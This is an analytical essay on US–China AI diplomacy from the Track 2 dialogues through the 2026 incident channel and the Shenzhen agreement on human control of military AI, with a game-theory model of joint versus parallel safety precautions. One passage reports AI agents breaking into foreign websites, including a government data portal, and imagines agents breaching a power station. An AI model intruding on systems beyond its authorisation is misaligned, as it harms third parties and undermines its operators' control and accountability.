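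The informal dialogues could not have settled the dispute over export controls, because scholars cannot promise chip licences. Hass's complaint concerns ordinary diplomatic groundwork, which the two governments could have done themselves, so it is not obvious that scholars should have had to do it. The advice that the Brookings–Tsinghua organisers published before the Geneva meeting would not have narrowed the agenda much. They recommended that officials discuss military escalation, cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, dangerous pathogens, and deepfake videos in elections, which is far too much for one meeting.

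The failure is also evidence against strong claims about what Track 2 talks can achieve. By May 2024 the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had met nine times, and INHR's dialogue on military AI had been running since 2018, yet the official delegations still arrived with different agendas. Two governments can evidently be unprepared for an official meeting despite years of informal talks, at least if nobody uses those talks to plan it.

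### Did Track 2 make the nuclear statement possible?

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. The White House said they had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs considers this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally said that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

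Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part in INHR's dialogue, told NPR that the statement was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track 2 talks on the subject. NPR, in a summary carried by KPBS, said more cautiously that the informal talks helped to "tee up" the agreement. If the talks merely helped, the presidents might have made the same statement without them.

The order of events fits both versions. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had published their agreement on nuclear weapons at least six months before the presidents announced theirs. But the US government had adopted the principle even earlier, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Track 2 talks may have influenced that document too, but in 2024 Washington did not need persuading. The informal talks could have affected the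 2024 agreement only by making Beijing more willing to agree, or by letting Washington know that Beijing was willing.

The texts are similar in content but not in any unusual detail. According to the organisers, their teams agreed that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents' sentence leaves out responsibility and is broader, since "decisions regarding the use" could include the choice of target as well as the final order. Both texts refer to maintaining control, but it would be hard to write a sentence on this subject without similar words.

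Testimony is the weakest part of the case. Shanahan took part in the dialogues he praises, and had left the military before the governments negotiated the statement. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy at the White House under Biden, would be a better witness. In the same NPR report, she describes how officials used Track 2 to test terms for resuming military talks, but NPR doesn't quote her on the nuclear statement or quote any Chinese official. If a Chinese diplomat said that his ministry had accepted the idea after hearing about it from Tsinghua, that would be stronger evidence than American participants saying that they had been useful.

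There are at least two other explanations. AI Safety in China credits the official meeting in Geneva. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, keeps a count of Track 2 dialogues and has no obvious reason to play them down. The timing gives this explanation some support, because the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was already four years old when the presidents met at Woodside in 2023 and made no such statement, whereas the Geneva meeting came after Woodside. But if the Geneva meeting was as shambolic as Hass says, it is hard to see how it produced an agreement on nuclear weapons. Perhaps it went better than he thinks, or perhaps diplomats agreed on the sentence while preparing for Lima.

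The other explanation is that the statement was easy to agree to. Neither country promised to change a weapon or let anyone inspect one, and two leaders at their final meeting would probably want something to announce. Competent negotiators might have needed only a few weeks to settle it. But even an easy promise can look suspicious when a rival proposes it. A Chinese official might have wondered whether the Americans were seeking information about China's nuclear command system, and a Chinese expert who had discussed the subject with Americans for years could have reassured him. This is plausible, but there is no public record that it happened.

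There is good evidence that experts in informal talks reached the same position before the presidents announced it. This seems more likely than not to have made China's agreement a little easier to get. The claim that the statement was possible only because of Track 2 goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that officials could not have managed without it.

The statement also left the harder questions open. Sun Chenghao, another expert at CISS, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. Armies may want AI to sort through radar and satellite data, for example. If such a system reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still control the decision, but almost everything he knew would come from the machine. Sun wants the two countries to agree on red lines for such systems and on more detailed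 ways to assess the risks. He would also ask other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, to accept the basic principle.

### The restart in Beijing

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in resuming the talks, and the two governments mostly argued about chips. By early 2026, people outside the Chinese government were asking for official talks again. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a new Track 1 dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

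New American models probably did more to change minds in Washington. Singer reports that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security holes that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of AI-run attacks on American banks. He expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

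Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to say "Let's put on guardrails" while the United States and China were competing.

AI Safety in China summarises proposals that several Chinese experts published around the time of the summit. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asked instead for narrow projects such as technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises based on hypothetical accidents, work on terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Track 2 dialogues already do most of these things, so she was in effect asking officials to adopt a method she knew. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had a similar list but added conditions. She wrote that China would exchange information as an equal and would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

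Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

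The change of setting could matter as much as anything the officials discussed. In 2024 China's foreign ministry met with the White House and the State Department. In 2026 China's commerce ministry made the Chinese announcement, and the treasury secretary spoke most about the talks on the American side. Trade negotiators meet often (this was their eighth round), so an AI dialogue attached to their talks is less likely to lapse. But they also negotiate what each country will sell the other, so Chinese negotiators may well raise American export limits during talks on AI safety, which is more or less what went wrong in Geneva.

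### The incident channel

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments published the agreements he reached with Trump. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

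ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the text, which are nearly identical but use different names for the technology, despite the earlier work on glossaries. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" and called the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's State Council said "in November" and called it AI. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

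A larger gap is that neither text defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who will answer calls on each side. The channel's purpose depends on the answers. If a company discovers its AI agents have broken into a foreign power station, its government might need to call within minutes to say the attack was not deliberate. A report of a stolen model could probably wait until the next day, and the victim might not want to report the theft to the likely thief.

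The power station resembles an example that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, gave in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November. OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites in other countries, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche wrote that if agents did the same to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. INHR's role-play about an aircraft shot down by mistake had raised the same difficulty years earlier. A government can deny responsibility in a phone call, but to be believed it would need evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions, and would have to be willing to hand it over.

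The idea for the channel may have come from Track 2, though there are other possible sources. Xiao, who takes part in a well-known dialogue, proposed something like it in May, four months before the governments agreed on a channel. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. But Cai asked for crisis communication and early warning in the same week, and governments have used hotlines since the Cold War. By September, American officials were proposing an alert system to China themselves. Xiao's proposal therefore shows only that at least one Track 2 participant wanted what the governments later agreed to.

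### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On November 10 Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against any "illusions" about their differences. Singer had recommended testing methods in May, and Xiao had put them on her list. The ideas again match, but many people shared them. Notably, a treasury secretary chose to present them to a group that convenes informal talks.

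Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. China objected, but Trump and Xi met as planned on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

The next day Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of it from the same interview. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. Many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The second version allows this, but the first seems to forbid it unless switching the gun on counts as being involved.

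It is also unclear whether China agreed to either version. No written statement after the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's wish that AI always remain under human control, which could refer to military AI, chatbots or both. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

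The Shenzhen agreement covers far more decisions than the 2024 nuclear statement, but the evidence that it exists is weaker, since governments had put the earlier one in writing. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how human oversight would work in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

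Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, so the presidents' meeting may have been the promised exchange. The presidents were due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The unofficial groups were active that autumn, mostly in public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October meeting at Brookings where experts discussed how the dialogue could work in practice. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced another discussion, on November 23, about the dialogue and the incident channel. Public events can interest officials in a problem, but participants can't suggest a tentative compromise there without it becoming public. Neither the officials nor the conveners have said that private meetings supplied any of the wording the governments used between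 September and November.

### Joint rules or parallel safety work

People who follow these talks disagree about what the talks should achieve. Some want the two countries to adopt the same rules. Others want each country to make its own AI safer and exchange only limited information. Sceptics think the talks waste time or help the rival country.

A simple example shows where they differ. Suppose a precaution, such as testing an AI model for three extra months, makes both countries safer by 2 units, because an accident in either could harm both. The country that takes the precaution also becomes less competitive. All the units are invented.

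- If the cost is below 2, each country should take the precaution whatever the other does.
- If the cost is between 2 and 4, neither should take it alone, but both are better off if both take it. At a cost of 3, for example, a country that acts alone ends up with 2 − 3, or −1. If both act, each gets 2 + 2 − 3, or 1.
- If the cost is above 4, the precaution is not worth taking even together.

The best argument for joint rules is that there are probably some important precautions that each country would take only if the other did too. Trump's remark about guardrails and competition describes this situation well. A leader who thinks that way will not slow his own companies down for the sake of safety, but he might if the rival's companies had to slow down too. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank in Beijing, adds that only the United States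 and China have the means to bring other countries into an effective system. Cai accepts the need for shared guardrails but insists that the two countries write them together and keep AI governance open to other countries.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment prefers what he calls "AI safety in parallel". He expects each government to act out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. In the terms of the model, he is counting on precautions that cost less than 2. His best argument is that even leading scientists don't know how to keep more powerful AI safe, so it matters more that both countries get better at building safe systems than that they follow the same rules. A treaty signed today might require tests that don't work.

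Exchanging information could also lower the cost of a precaution. Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to run a three-month test in three weeks and explains it to Chinese colleagues. The cost might fall from 3 to 1, and China would then have reason to run the test even without an agreement. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China too, particularly from its system of registering and testing models, which it has built without greatly slowing its companies. Leaders who know something about the other side's precautions are also less likely to assume it is taking none.

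Singer's position is close to Sheehan's. He wants a narrow conversation about testing for extreme risks, and both men reject "chips for safety", a bargain in which China would promise more safety work in return for looser export controls. Sheehan says that a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly, and that the Americans should walk away if a bargain is all the Chinese want. Xiao also asks for narrow projects, so experts in the two countries agree to some extent. This agreement may mean less than it seems to, because Xiao and Singer both work in Track 2, where people have probably heard one another's arguments many times.

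Sheehan admits that parallel work may not be enough. It does not help with precautions that cost between 2 and 4 unless better methods lower that cost. If the most important precaution is to stop training a certain kind of model, exchanging methods will not make its cost low.

The sceptics' best argument is that a joint rule rewards cheating. If obeying costs 3, a country that breaks the rule while its rival obeys gets 2 instead of 1, and the rival gets −1. Neither government can yet check what the other's laboratories are doing, so each has reason to expect the other to cheat. Some Americans also believe that their country's lead is a safety measure. Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. Someone who agrees with him will put the cost of any pause far above 4. American sceptics can also point to the safety meeting in Geneva, which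 Chinese diplomats used to complain about chips.

Chinese sceptics also argue that safety may be a pretext for holding China back, because the United States talks about shared risks while cutting off the chips that Chinese companies need. Cai warns against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. The rule on remote access, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, is unlikely to have eased her concern.

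That rule also counts against the American sceptics' view that talks are a way for China to win concessions. If they were right, Washington would probably have delayed the restriction until the presidents had met, but it did not. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. This is only one case, and a different administration might be easier to sway, but it suggests that a government can discuss safety with a rival and still refuse to sell it chips.

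The objections are also much stronger against some proposals than others. Cheating is a serious problem for a promise to stop training powerful models, but less of one for an exchange of testing methods, where a country that ignores what it learns mostly harms itself. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. If so, Chinese progress could make Trump less willing to allow talks even as experts come to see them as more urgent.

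Some critics don't want to wait for either government. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Advocates of joint rules think no country will make that kind of sacrifice alone. Ansari evidently thinks the danger is great enough to justify it, which in the model means the precaution is worth more than 2 to the country that takes it. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how dangerous AI is.
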